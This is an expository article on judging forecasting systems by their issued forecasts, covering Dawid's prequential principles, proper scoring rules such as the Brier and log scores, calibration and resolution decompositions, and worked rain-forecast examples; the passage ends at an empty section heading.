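# Predictions of the future as a test of whether a system has an accurate model of its environment

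## What it means to test a system by its forecasts

Testing a system by its forecasts means having it state in advance how probable various observations are, and then comparing those probabilities with what happens. The system may be a person, a statistical model, a weather service or a computer program. The test requires only a list of forecasts and a list of results, so nobody has to look inside the system or accept its theory. Meteorologists have graded forecasters this way since the nineteenth century. Many people also take success at prediction as evidence that the system has an accurate model of its environment. Whether it is good evidence depends on what "an accurate model" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

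### Forecasts, outcomes and forecasting systems

Daily rain forecasts show all the parts of such a test. The forecast is the probability a forecaster gives each evening that it will rain in a certain town the next day. The event needs a definition precise enough that two people reading the same rain gauge would agree on whether it occurred. Marsh (2007) explains in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* that when the US National Weather Service gives a "30 percent chance" of showers, it means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point over a stated period. The outcome is whether the gauge then shows that the event occurred, which statisticians usually code as 1 for rain and 0 for none.

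The environment is whatever produces the outcomes being forecast. For rain, that is the atmosphere, which behaves the same way regardless of the forecast. In other cases, the environment responds to the system's own behaviour. For example, a central bank can change the wages and prices it forecasts by publishing its inflation forecast.

In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the British statistician Philip Dawid describes a cycle in which the forecaster looks at the outcomes so far, forecasts the next one, observes it, and repeats. At the end, the whole run of forecasts is assessed against the whole run of outcomes. The forecaster can learn along the way. A weather forecaster, for example, bases each forecast on everything that has happened up to that evening. As Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the forecaster does not set the probabilities for every day of the coming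 year in advance.

A single forecast is nearly impossible to grade. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Testers therefore collect many forecasts. They can check calibration, for instance by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. They can also add up penalties from a scoring rule, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number.

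A forecasting system is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history of outcomes. Some forecasters have no such rule. Dawid counts day-by-day weather forecasts as an example, and that seems right for a human forecaster, who can give a probability for tomorrow without having settled what she would have said if last week had been dry. A computer program normally does have such a rule, since anyone can feed it a made-up history and read off the forecast.

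### A two-day example

Take a forecasting system, A, that covers only two days. On the first evening it gives rain a probability of 0.3. If the first day turns out wet, it gives 0.6 for the second day, and if the first day turns out dry, it gives 0.2. Those three numbers are the entire system. System B is the same except that after a wet first day it gives 0.9. Multiplying the forecasts along each possible course of events gives the probability of that course:

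| Course of events | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, then rain | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Rain, then dry | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Dry, then rain | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Dry, then dry | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

Each column adds up to 1 and is a joint probability distribution, meaning a single distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. The forecasts can also be recovered from these distributions. In A's column, dividing 0.18 by the sum of 0.18 and 0.12 gives back A's forecast of 0.6. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), state that for sequences of any length, a rule that gives a forecast after every history is equivalent to one joint distribution over the sequence, leaving aside histories to which the distribution gives zero probability.

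But only one sequence of weather occurs. If both days are dry, systems A and B will each have issued the forecasts 0.3 and 0.2, so no method of grading the issued forecasts can separate them, even though they differ a great deal on how long wet spells last. They also differ on how probable rain on the second day was as of the first evening. A's probability is 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32, and B's is 0.41. Dawid and Vovk use this quantity, the marginal probability, as an example of something that nobody can work out from the issued forecasts and the outcomes alone.

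A system for *n* days contains 2ⁿ − 1 forecasts but issues only *n* of them. For a 30-day month, it issues 30 forecasts out of more than a billion.

A longer record does help if the systems are simple. Suppose A and B use the same numbers every day, so that only yesterday's weather matters. Then the first wet day separates them, and a month with ten wet days tests the "after rain" number about ten times. But the two lists don't show that the systems follow such a simple rule. Nor do they show that the weather after the next wet day will resemble the weather after the last one, which is an assumption about the environment, though it may be a very reasonable one.

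### Three meanings of "accurate model"

If a forecaster has done well for years on every test anyone thought to apply, the most modest conclusion is that its probabilities were right for the history that occurred. Which probabilities are right depends on the information the forecaster had. Someone with only a calendar might correctly give rain a probability of 0.3 on a day when someone with a radar picture correctly gives it 0.9. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, accepts this dependence and also treats probability as a purely theoretical term with no direct counterpart in the physical world. On his account, forecasts can therefore be right only in the sense that they pass tests against outcomes.

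A more ambitious claim is that the system's probabilities are also right for histories and actions that did not occur. System B may be badly wrong about wet spells, and testing it during a dry fortnight would not reveal the error. If the system is a computer program, anyone can enter an imaginary wet week and see its forecast for the following day, but there is no measured rainfall to compare with that forecast. Even an infinitely long record does not remove this difficulty. Dawid describes a demanding set of calibration tests. If two forecasting systems that a computer could run pass all the tests on the same endless sequence of outcomes, their forecasts for that sequence must converge. He adds in a footnote that this does not show whether they agree on any other sequence.

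Actions raise a related problem, which Dawid illustrates with aspirin. He compares patients whom a doctor makes take aspirin, patients whom a doctor makes go without, and patients who decide for themselves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who decide for themselves leave mild headaches alone, and these last an hour, but take aspirin for severe ones, which then last three. A system that has observed only these people will forecast three hours for anyone who has taken a pill, and its forecasts for them will keep being right. If a doctor then gives everybody aspirin, the same forecast will fail for all the mild headaches. Statisticians call the doctor's step an intervention, because it sets a variable that was previously only observed. People can often try an intervention, unlike a history that never happened. Dawid points out that comparing frequencies across the three situations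 can test the claim that it makes no difference how the patient came to take the aspirin. Forecasts can therefore check this kind of accuracy, but only for actions that somebody takes.

In the strongest sense, a system has an accurate world model (a representation of the environment's states and of how they change) only if its internal states and rules match those of the environment. Each part of the model must be correct, not only its final output. Even perfect forecasts on every possible history do not guarantee such a match.

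Systems that work differently can make identical forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives rain the probability (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days out of *n*, so that after 3 wet days in 10 it gives 4/12, or one third. Dawid obtains this formula for a system that treats each day as the toss of a coin of unknown bias, starts with every bias equally probable, and updates by Bayes's theorem. A program that contains nothing resembling a coin, and only keeps two counts and divides, gives the same forecast after every history. Different environments can also produce outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose an urn starts with one white and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with a new one of the same colour. After *r* white balls in *n* draws, the probability that the next is white is again (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The urn's contents keep changing, yet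 its draws have the same joint distribution as tosses of a coin with one unchanging bias, provided the coin comes from a batch in which all biases are equally common. No number of forecasts of the outcomes alone can distinguish the urn from the coin, but looking into the urn or tampering with it would.

How much this matters is contested. Dawid notes that two causal models can agree about everything anyone could observe and differ only about quantities no one could observe, such as how much longer a particular headache would have lasted without the aspirin. He considers such differences metaphysical and thinks science should do without them. But some internal differences concern matters of fact, such as what an urn contains. Most of the argument over forecasting records is about which of three kinds of accuracy a record can test: accuracy about what happened, accuracy about what did not happen,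 or a match between the system's workings and the world's.

### Where the idea came from

The practice began with weather forecasting. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the response. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado", without studying the weather, would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted tornadoes 100 times and been right 28 times. Gilbert proposed a better measure, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce soon published another. A perfect record scores 1 on both. Finley scored 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's, so his score evidently depended heavily on the choice of measure.

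Finley's forecasts were plain yes-or-no statements. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke, in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, though Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that parts of the reasoning are older. Numerical probabilities made a new kind of grading possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by predicting whatever would earn a good grade instead of what they thought would happen, and proposed a score meant to remove the temptation. From 1965 the National Weather Service issued rain probabilities to the public nationwide. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), a review, reports that the field had very large sets of forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail, and describes this as unique to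 meteorology.

A second source was philosophical. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities have meaning only for observable things. He therefore started with the probabilities of actual sequences of heads and tails, rather than the probability that a coin has a bias of one half. He proved that anyone whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the tosses will forecast exactly as if they believed in a fixed, unknown bias. The bias is then a by-product of the forecasts, and nobody has to suppose that it exists.

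*Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) presents a general approach to statistics that Dawid called prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Its central principle is that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid recalls coming to doubt the point of estimating an unknown average when nobody could ever check the answer, and wanting to make statements that observation could test. He also says that he found the meteorologists' ideas much more sensible than what statisticians were saying and doing.

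### Three views of a forecasting record

That principle leads to the first of three views about what a forecasting record is worth, which is that only the issued forecasts and the outcomes should count, not whether the theory behind the forecasts is true. The second view is that knowledge of the world consists of predictions, so knowing something about an environment means being able to forecast what one would observe there, including after actions one might take. The third view is that a good forecaster can still have a wrong model, because rules and internal states quite unlike those of the environment can produce good forecasts.

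## How proper scoring rules measure the accuracy of a forecast

All three views depend on being able to measure how accurate forecasts were by comparing them with the outcomes. Testers usually do this by adding up penalties from a scoring rule. Under many scoring rules, a forecaster can expect a lower penalty if she states a probability she doesn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if she can never lower her expected penalty this way.

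In an imaginary town, air pressure falls on half of all days. The chance of rain is 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others, so it rains on half of all days overall. Forecaster A ignores the barometer and says 0.5 every day. Forecaster B says 0.9 when the pressure is falling and 0.1 when it isn't. Forecaster C also uses the barometer but exaggerates, saying 1 when the pressure is falling and 0 when it isn't. B's probabilities are the right ones for anybody who has only a barometer. A and C are both wrong, and which of them is further off depends on the scoring rule.

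### The Brier score

If a forecaster gives rain the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². When B says 0.9, a wet day costs 0.01 and a dry day costs 0.81. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for "no rain" as well, which doubles every number and changes no ranking.)

Suppose that the chance of rain is really *q*. The penalty will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected penalty is

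*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, *q*(1 − *q*). The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if she reports *q* and positive if she reports anything else. Only reporting *q* therefore minimizes her expected penalty, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, no report does better than *q*, but another report may do equally well.

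If *q* is the forecaster's belief, the algebra shows that she expects her best score from reporting it honestly, which was Brier's concern. The same algebra applies when *q* is the actual chance of rain. A test of a system's model relies on this second case, in which a forecaster who reports that chance will score best on average, whatever anyone believes.

On a day of falling pressure *q* is 0.9, so B's expected penalty is 0.09, A's is (0.5 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.25, and C's is (1 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.10. On the other days the probabilities are reversed and the expected penalties are the same, so these are also the averages over all days. The rule remains proper when the penalties are added up over a sequence of forecasts. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021) prove this for systems that look back a fixed number of steps in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule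 Minimization*.

### The log score

The log score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When B gives rain a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the day is wet and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it is dry. The penalty is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

With a true chance *q* and a report *p*, the expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). An honest report would have an expected penalty of −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). The excess over this is

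*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative because ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. The negative of the excess is *q* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), which is therefore at most (*p* − *q*) + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)) = 0. The excess is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the log score is strictly proper too.

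In the town, A's log score is ln 2, or 0.693, and B's averages 0.325. C's score is infinite because the outcome C called impossible occurs on one day in ten.

B scores best under both rules, as propriety guarantees, but C beats A on the Brier score and loses to A on the log score. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because these figures are already long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, that such disagreement is unavoidable. The best forecaster wins in the long run under every proper rule, but the rules disagree about imperfect forecasters even with infinite data.

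C's bad result on the log score also depends on a very small difference in the stated probabilities. A forecaster who said 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 1 and 0 would average 0.692, slightly better than A. One who said 0.9999 and 0.0001 would average 0.921, much worse than A. Both would have a Brier score of 0.100 to three decimal places.

### A rule that favours exaggeration

Another possible penalty is absolute error, the distance between *p* and *y*. If B says 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 if it rains and 0.9 if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is *q*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is above one half, this falls as *p* rises, so the best report is 1, and when *q* is below one half, the best report is 0.

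So on absolute error B averages 0.18 and C averages 0.10. B could nearly halve its average error by announcing certainties that the barometer doesn't justify. A forecaster who thought the chance of rain was 51% would also minimize her expected error by saying 100%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note that the linear score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". This score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, which for a yes-or-no event equals one minus the absolute error.

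Counting correct forecasts, the measure that made Finley's tornado forecasts look good, has the milder fault of giving some false reports the same score as honest ones. If a forecast counts as correct whenever the outcome it gave the higher probability occurs, the rule is proper, since nobody gains by a false report, but it isn't strictly proper. B and C would both be right on 90% of days, and so would someone who said 0.6 and 0.4.

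A forecaster who exaggerates can also beat an honest one under a strictly proper rule if the record is short. The likelier outcome occurs on 90% of days, and C's Brier score is then 0 against B's 0.01. On the other 10%, C's penalty is 1 against B's 0.81. Over ten days there is a 35% chance that no surprise occurs, and C then finishes ahead. A strictly proper rule guarantees only that honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty, so it protects a tester who averages over many forecasts but gives much less protection in a short contest with one prize for the winner.

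### The construction behind every proper rule

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single construction produces all of them. Let *H*(*q*) be the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports *q* when the true probability is *q*. For the Brier score, *H*(*q*) = *q*(1 − *q*). Its graph is an arch that rises from 0 at *q* = 0 to 0.25 at *q* = 0.5, then falls to 0 at *q* = 1.

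If the report is fixed at *p* while the true chance *q* varies, the expected penalty is *q* times the penalty for a wet day plus 1 − *q* times the penalty for a dry day, so its graph is a straight line. The line meets the arch at *q* = *p*, where the report is correct. If the rule is proper, the line never dips below the arch, because wherever it did, a false report would have a lower expected penalty than an honest one. The line must therefore be a tangent to the arch. Only a concave curve, one that bends downwards like an arch, lies below all its tangents, so *H* must be concave.

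The argument also runs backwards. Take any concave curve and draw its tangent at *p*. The height of the tangent at *q* = 1 is the penalty to charge if it rains, and the height at *q* = 0 is the penalty to charge if it doesn't. Writing *H*′ for the slope, these are

rain: *H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*)

no rain: *H*(*p*) − *pH*′(*p*).

If *H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), the slope is 1 − 2*p* and the formulas give the Brier score, (1 − *p*)² and *p*². If *H*(*p*) is Shannon's entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), they give the log score. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments.

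Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. McCarthy also characterised the proper rules for events with finitely many possible outcomes, and L. J. Savage developed the result in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery prove a version for outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities. Their curves are convex rather than concave because they treat scores as rewards to maximise instead of penalties to minimise.

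The curves show why the two rules treat C so differently. The tangent to the Brier arch at *p* = 1 has a slope of −1, so its height at *q* = 0.9 is 0.10, barely above the arch's height of 0.09. The entropy curve becomes vertical at its ends, so its tangent at *p* = 1 is infinitely high everywhere except at *q* = 1.

A 1989 theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, gives this difference a practical meaning. Suppose each resident of the town can pay *c* to protect some property against rain, and loses 1 if the property is unprotected when it rains. A resident who trusts the forecast pays whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If the day stays dry, a resident who paid has wasted *c*. If it rains, a resident who didn't pay has lost 1 when paying *c* would have prevented the loss, so has wasted 1 − *c*. Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is the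 total waste across a population of such residents, and the rules differ only in how many residents they assume at each value of *c*.

The Brier score corresponds to costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a day of falling pressure, A misleads everyone whose cost lies between 0.5 and 0.9, who should pay for protection but don't. C misleads only those with costs between 0.9 and 1, who pay slightly more than protection is worth. With costs spread evenly, A does far more damage. The log score corresponds to costs distributed in proportion to 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so C's small error does infinite harm. Choosing between the two rules is in effect choosing whose decisions matter, so there seems to be no neutral answer to whether A or C is the better forecaster.

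### Forecasts of quantities

A forecaster can state a probability distribution for a temperature or an amount of rain. The log score then uses only the probability density at the observed value. José Bernardo defended this in 1979, arguing that only the probability near the true value should count. According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite and proposed rules that give credit for near misses.

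The most popular such rule in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score. It is the Brier score for the event that the temperature does not exceed a threshold, integrated over all possible thresholds. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who was certain of 21 gets a penalty of 1 degree, and one who was certain of 30 gets a penalty of 10 degrees. The log score would give both forecasters an infinite penalty.

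Waghmare and Ziegel also report that proper rules in general cannot assess the tails of a distribution, meaning its most extreme values. Under weak conditions on the rule, for any true distribution there is another with a quite different tail whose expected score is as close to the best as one likes. Rare yes-or-no events illustrate the problem. If the daily chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster always says 1 in 10,000, the error adds less than a millionth to her expected Brier score and 0.0014 to her expected log score. A system could therefore have an almost perfect average score even if its model was wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of the event people most need to know about.

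### Calibration and resolution

A single average also hides the reason for a bad score. A's trouble is ignorance, whereas C has the right information and overstates what follows from it. Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), separated these by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calculating the three terms starts with grouping the days by forecast and finding how often it rained in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency of rain, with each group weighted by its number of days. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the frequency over all days, with the same weights. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the frequency over all days. In the town *f* is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every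 forecaster.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5 every day) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B (0.9 or 0.1) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| C (1 or 0) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | infinite |

A is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on exactly half of the days when A forecasts a 50% chance of rain, but A knows nothing about the barometer. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and some forecasting methods guarantee it in the long run whatever the weather does. Only C is miscalibrated, but C's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones as well as B's do.

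Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to reach the same terms. The method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days that received that forecast. For C, this correction turns every 1 into 0.9 and every 0 into 0.1, which gives B's forecasts. The method also uses a constant forecast of the overall frequency of rain, which in this town is A's forecast. Calibration error is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the corrected ones (0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01). Resolution is the score of the constant forecast minus the score of the corrected ones (0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16). Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast (0.25).

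*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error, and that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term. On the log score, the uncertainty is 0.693 and B's resolution is 0.368. C has the same resolution but an infinite calibration error.

Resolution measures the information in the forecasts, even if the forecaster misuses it. Suppose a forecaster reads the barometer backwards and says 0.1 when pressure is falling and 0.9 otherwise. Her Brier score is 0.73, far worse than A's, but her resolution is still 0.16. Her score is worse entirely because of a calibration error of 0.64. A listener who noticed the pattern could swap the two numbers and have B's forecasts. The decomposition doesn't show whether such a forecaster has a good model of the weather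 with one wrong sign or simply a bad model.

With real data, the terms also depend on how the tester groups the forecasts. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each day forms its own group, and the frequency of rain in that group can only be 0 or 1. The entire Brier score then counts as calibration error, and the forecaster gets the highest possible resolution, however good or bad the forecasts are. Testers avoid this by merging nearby probabilities or fitting a smooth curve, but chance variation remains. Over 100 days, B's measured calibration error would average about 0.002, although the true figure is zero.

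### The Chicago record

The usual way to display calibration is a reliability diagram. For rain forecasts, it plots the frequency of rain against the forecast probability, which forecasters commonly state in tenths from 0 to 1. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, reproduces Dawid's 1986 diagram of 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that one forecaster in Chicago made between 1972 and 1976. Davis considers the forecasts well calibrated and says nobody could doubt that the forecaster was doing a good job.

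That judgement depends on the number of forecasts. If the forecaster had used the eleven values equally often, each point would be based on about 256 forecasts. The frequency for a value near 0.5 would then typically differ from the true one by about three percentage points by chance. A record of this length can therefore show that a forecaster habitually says 50% when the right figure is 60%, but probably not when it is 52%.

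The diagram alone does not show how much the forecaster knew, because someone who always stated Chicago's average frequency of rain would produce a single point that also lies on the diagonal. For a calibrated forecaster, resolution equals the variance of the forecasts, so a reader also needs to know how often she used each value, especially values far from the average.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that weather forecasters could produce reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Bickel and Kim (2008) found mixed results when they checked the rain probabilities of The Weather Channel, a large American provider, at 42 locations over 14 months. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, but those below 0.3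 and above 0.9 were not, and overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Forecasts more than six days ahead were miscalibrated and artificially avoided 0.5. Bickel and Kim trace the errors at the extremes to the company's forecasting procedure, so in this case poor calibration was evidence of a fault in how the forecasts were made.

### Why a score does not show how good a forecast could have been

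Suppose that in a different town, each day's rain is as unpredictable as the toss of a fair coin, and no instrument helps. Someone forecasting there who said 0.5 every day, as A does, would be doing as well as anyone could, while A is ignoring a barometer that would cut the penalty by almost two thirds. Yet both forecasters would have an average Brier score of 0.25, and every term of the decomposition would also be the same.

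A tester sees the sum (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over many days, but needs the first term alone to know how far the forecaster fell short. Separating the terms requires *q*, which nobody observes. Since *q* also depends on the forecaster's information, someone in the town with a radar picture might average 0.02, and B's 0.09 would then look poor. Murphy's uncertainty term is only the score of a constant forecast, and B gets well below it by reading a barometer, so his description of it as measuring the uncertainty "inherent in the events" can mislead.

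*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a forum post about this difficulty, suggests comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score her forecasts imply. Someone who says 0.7 expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if she believes what she says. In the town, A expects 0.25 and B expects 0.09, and both get the score they expect. C expects 0 but gets 0.10. This exposes C's overconfidence, but A passes as easily as B because the comparison tests whether forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, and both do.

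Scores can be used to compare forecasters who predicted the same events. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparisons across different places or seasons mix up the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the weather. In a desert town where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 0.01 chance of rain every morning without looking at any data has a Brier score of 0.0099, about a ninth of B's.

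Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure how much of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score a forecaster closes. With the constant forecast as the reference, A's skill is 0, B's is 0.64 and C's is 0.60. The lazy forecaster in the desert also gets 0. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed that what a forecaster can gain by reporting a probability they don't believe becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so this matters mainly when there are few forecasts.

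The choice of reference is a harder problem. Siegert used the continuous ranked probability score to examine forecasts of average European summer temperature for the 27 years from 1983 to 2009. The forecasts had an average penalty of 0.138 degrees, and correcting their calibration lowered this only to 0.136. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against a constant forecast based on the whole period. Siegert then used a reference that predicted each summer partly from the one before, which makes use of the warming trend. The resolution of the same forecasts fell to 0.043, so almost half of their apparent merit had come from comparing them with a weak reference.

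## The first view: judge only the issued forecasts and what happened

A scoring rule can rank forecasters who predicted the same events, but it can't show whether the best of them had the right probabilities, because nobody observes them. Philip Dawid responded by building statistics on things people do observe. In his interview with Vovk and Shafer, he recalls his colleague Dennis Lindley's saying that statisticians should concentrate on the Roman letters, not the Greek ones. By convention, Roman letters such as *x* and *y* stand for observations, and Greek letters such as *θ* stand for parameters, the unknown constants in a model.

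If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on a hundred evenings and half of the following days are dry, anyone can see that something is wrong with the forecasts. We usually can't check an estimate of the parameter *θ* this way. Dawid makes an exception for parameters that mean something outside the model, such as the speed of light, though he says they have played no important role in his work. Other parameters, like the bias of a coin in de Finetti's theory, exist only as part of a description.

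Dawid doesn't believe that a true probability distribution produced the data: "I think there's just data." Most statisticians suppose that there is one and that their job is to find it. For Dawid, a model is a tool for understanding data and making forecasts. Davis similarly recommends judging banks' models of financial risk by whether they have done what the banks built them to do, not by whether they are correct. People who believe in a true distribution can still use Dawid's tests, and one way to justify the tests is to assume that such a distribution exists.

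### Two principles

Dawid's central principle is that a test should use only the issued forecasts and the outcomes. Dawid and Vovk call this the weak prequential principle. It excludes the forecaster's reasons and what she would have forecast if events had gone differently.

The program that counts wet days gives rain the probability (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days in *n*. If it rains on 80% of days, the forecasts soon settle near 0.8. Before the first day, however, the program's probability of rain on any given day was one half. Dawid and Vovk use this case to show the problem with comparing the frequency of rain with those initial probabilities. The program would fail, even though a frequency of 80% is no less likely than 50% under its own joint distribution. If the tester compares the frequency with the issued forecasts instead, the program passes.

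The weak principle isn't enough by itself, because it allows useless tests. Dawid and Vovk note that a test everybody passes satisfies it, and so does a test everybody fails. A tester also needs to know how often a test would fail a forecaster whose probabilities were right. That rate could depend on the whole forecasting system, and the tester has seen only a small part of it. The strong prequential principle requires the probability statements that justify a test to hold whatever the rest of the system is like.

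In an example adapted from Dawid and Vovk, somebody sets a wheel to match each day's forecast, then spins it to decide that day's weather. If the forecast is 0.3, rain covers 30% of the wheel. The forecasts therefore give the correct probabilities, whatever method the forecaster uses. A test obeys the strong principle if its chance of failing a forecaster in this example is the same for every forecasting method, at least approximately and over long records.

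### Identical forecasts with different test results

Dawid and Vovk give an example in which an ordinary significance test breaks the strong principle. Two systems forecast a quantity each day, such as the number of degrees by which the temperature exceeds its seasonal average. Every forecast is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a stated mean and variance. Both systems start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4/3, and use a variance of 1 from the second day onwards. They differ in how they choose the mean:

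- The autoregressive system forecasts half of the previous day's value.
- The independent system forecasts 2 every day, whatever has happened.

Now suppose that the outcome is 4 every day. Half of 4 is 2, so the two systems issue exactly the same forecasts throughout.

A tester picks a day in advance, say the tenth, and calculates the probability each system assigned to a value at least as high as the one observed. For the independent system, the observed value of 4 is two standard deviations above the mean of 2, and the probability is 0.023. The autoregressive system's distribution for the tenth day, calculated before any outcomes were known, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4/3, so 4 is 3.46 standard deviations above the mean and the probability is 0.00027. A tester who rejects systems at the 0.001 level would reject the autoregressive system and keep the independent one, although their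 forecasts and outcomes were identical.

The figure of 0.00027 is a grade for a forecast that the autoregressive system never issued, its first-day forecast for the tenth day. The system does seem to have implied on the first day that a 4 on the tenth was almost impossible, and to have been wrong about that. But someone who wants to grade ten-day forecasts should ask every system for them in advance. A tester who has only the one-day forecasts can't calculate either figure.

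A better test shows that both systems are equally bad. Each day after the first, the outcome is 2 above the forecast mean, and the forecast standard deviation is 1. After *n* such days the errors add up to 2*n*, but their sum should have a standard deviation of only √*n*. The total is 2√*n* standard deviations from zero, which is 6 after nine days. Dawid and Vovk add that using the sum of the outcomes as the test statistic would have given almost the same significance level for both systems in a long record. Leaving aside the first day, the autoregressive system gives that sum a mean of 0 and a variance of about 4*n*, while the independent system gives it a mean of 2*n* and a variance of *n*. The observed sum is 4*n*, so it is about 2√*n* standard deviations from the mean in both cases.

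### Calibration and Dawid's 1982 theorem

For yes-or-no events, the simplest test that obeys both principles checks whether the average of *y* − *p*, the outcome minus the forecast, approaches zero.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts all come from a single joint distribution, expects to be well calibrated. The main idea is that if the outcomes also come from that distribution, each error *y* − *p* has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before, so the errors are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances, none of which can exceed 1/4. After *n* days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. In the full theorem, the average error converges to zero with probability one. The argument holds for any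 joint distribution the forecaster uses, so the test satisfies the strong principle.

The theorem is about what the forecaster should believe, and her beliefs may be wrong. Dawid thought the theorem had "destructive implications" for the idea that coherence is the standard of rational belief. Suppose it has rained on half of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. Most people would advise her to raise her probabilities. But her joint distribution has already fixed what she will forecast after every history, including this one, and it gives long-run miscalibration a probability of zero. Oakes (1985) reports Dawid's conclusion that she can't adjust her later forecasts for past miscalibration and remain coherent.

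Calibration over all days is a weak test. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always forecasts 0.5 passes it. Dawid therefore also requires calibration on selected days, such as those that follow a dry day, where this forecaster fails badly. The tester may select days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome. By the same argument, a forecaster who has the right joint distribution will also be calibrated on the selected days, provided there are infinitely many of them.

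### Tests for a finite record

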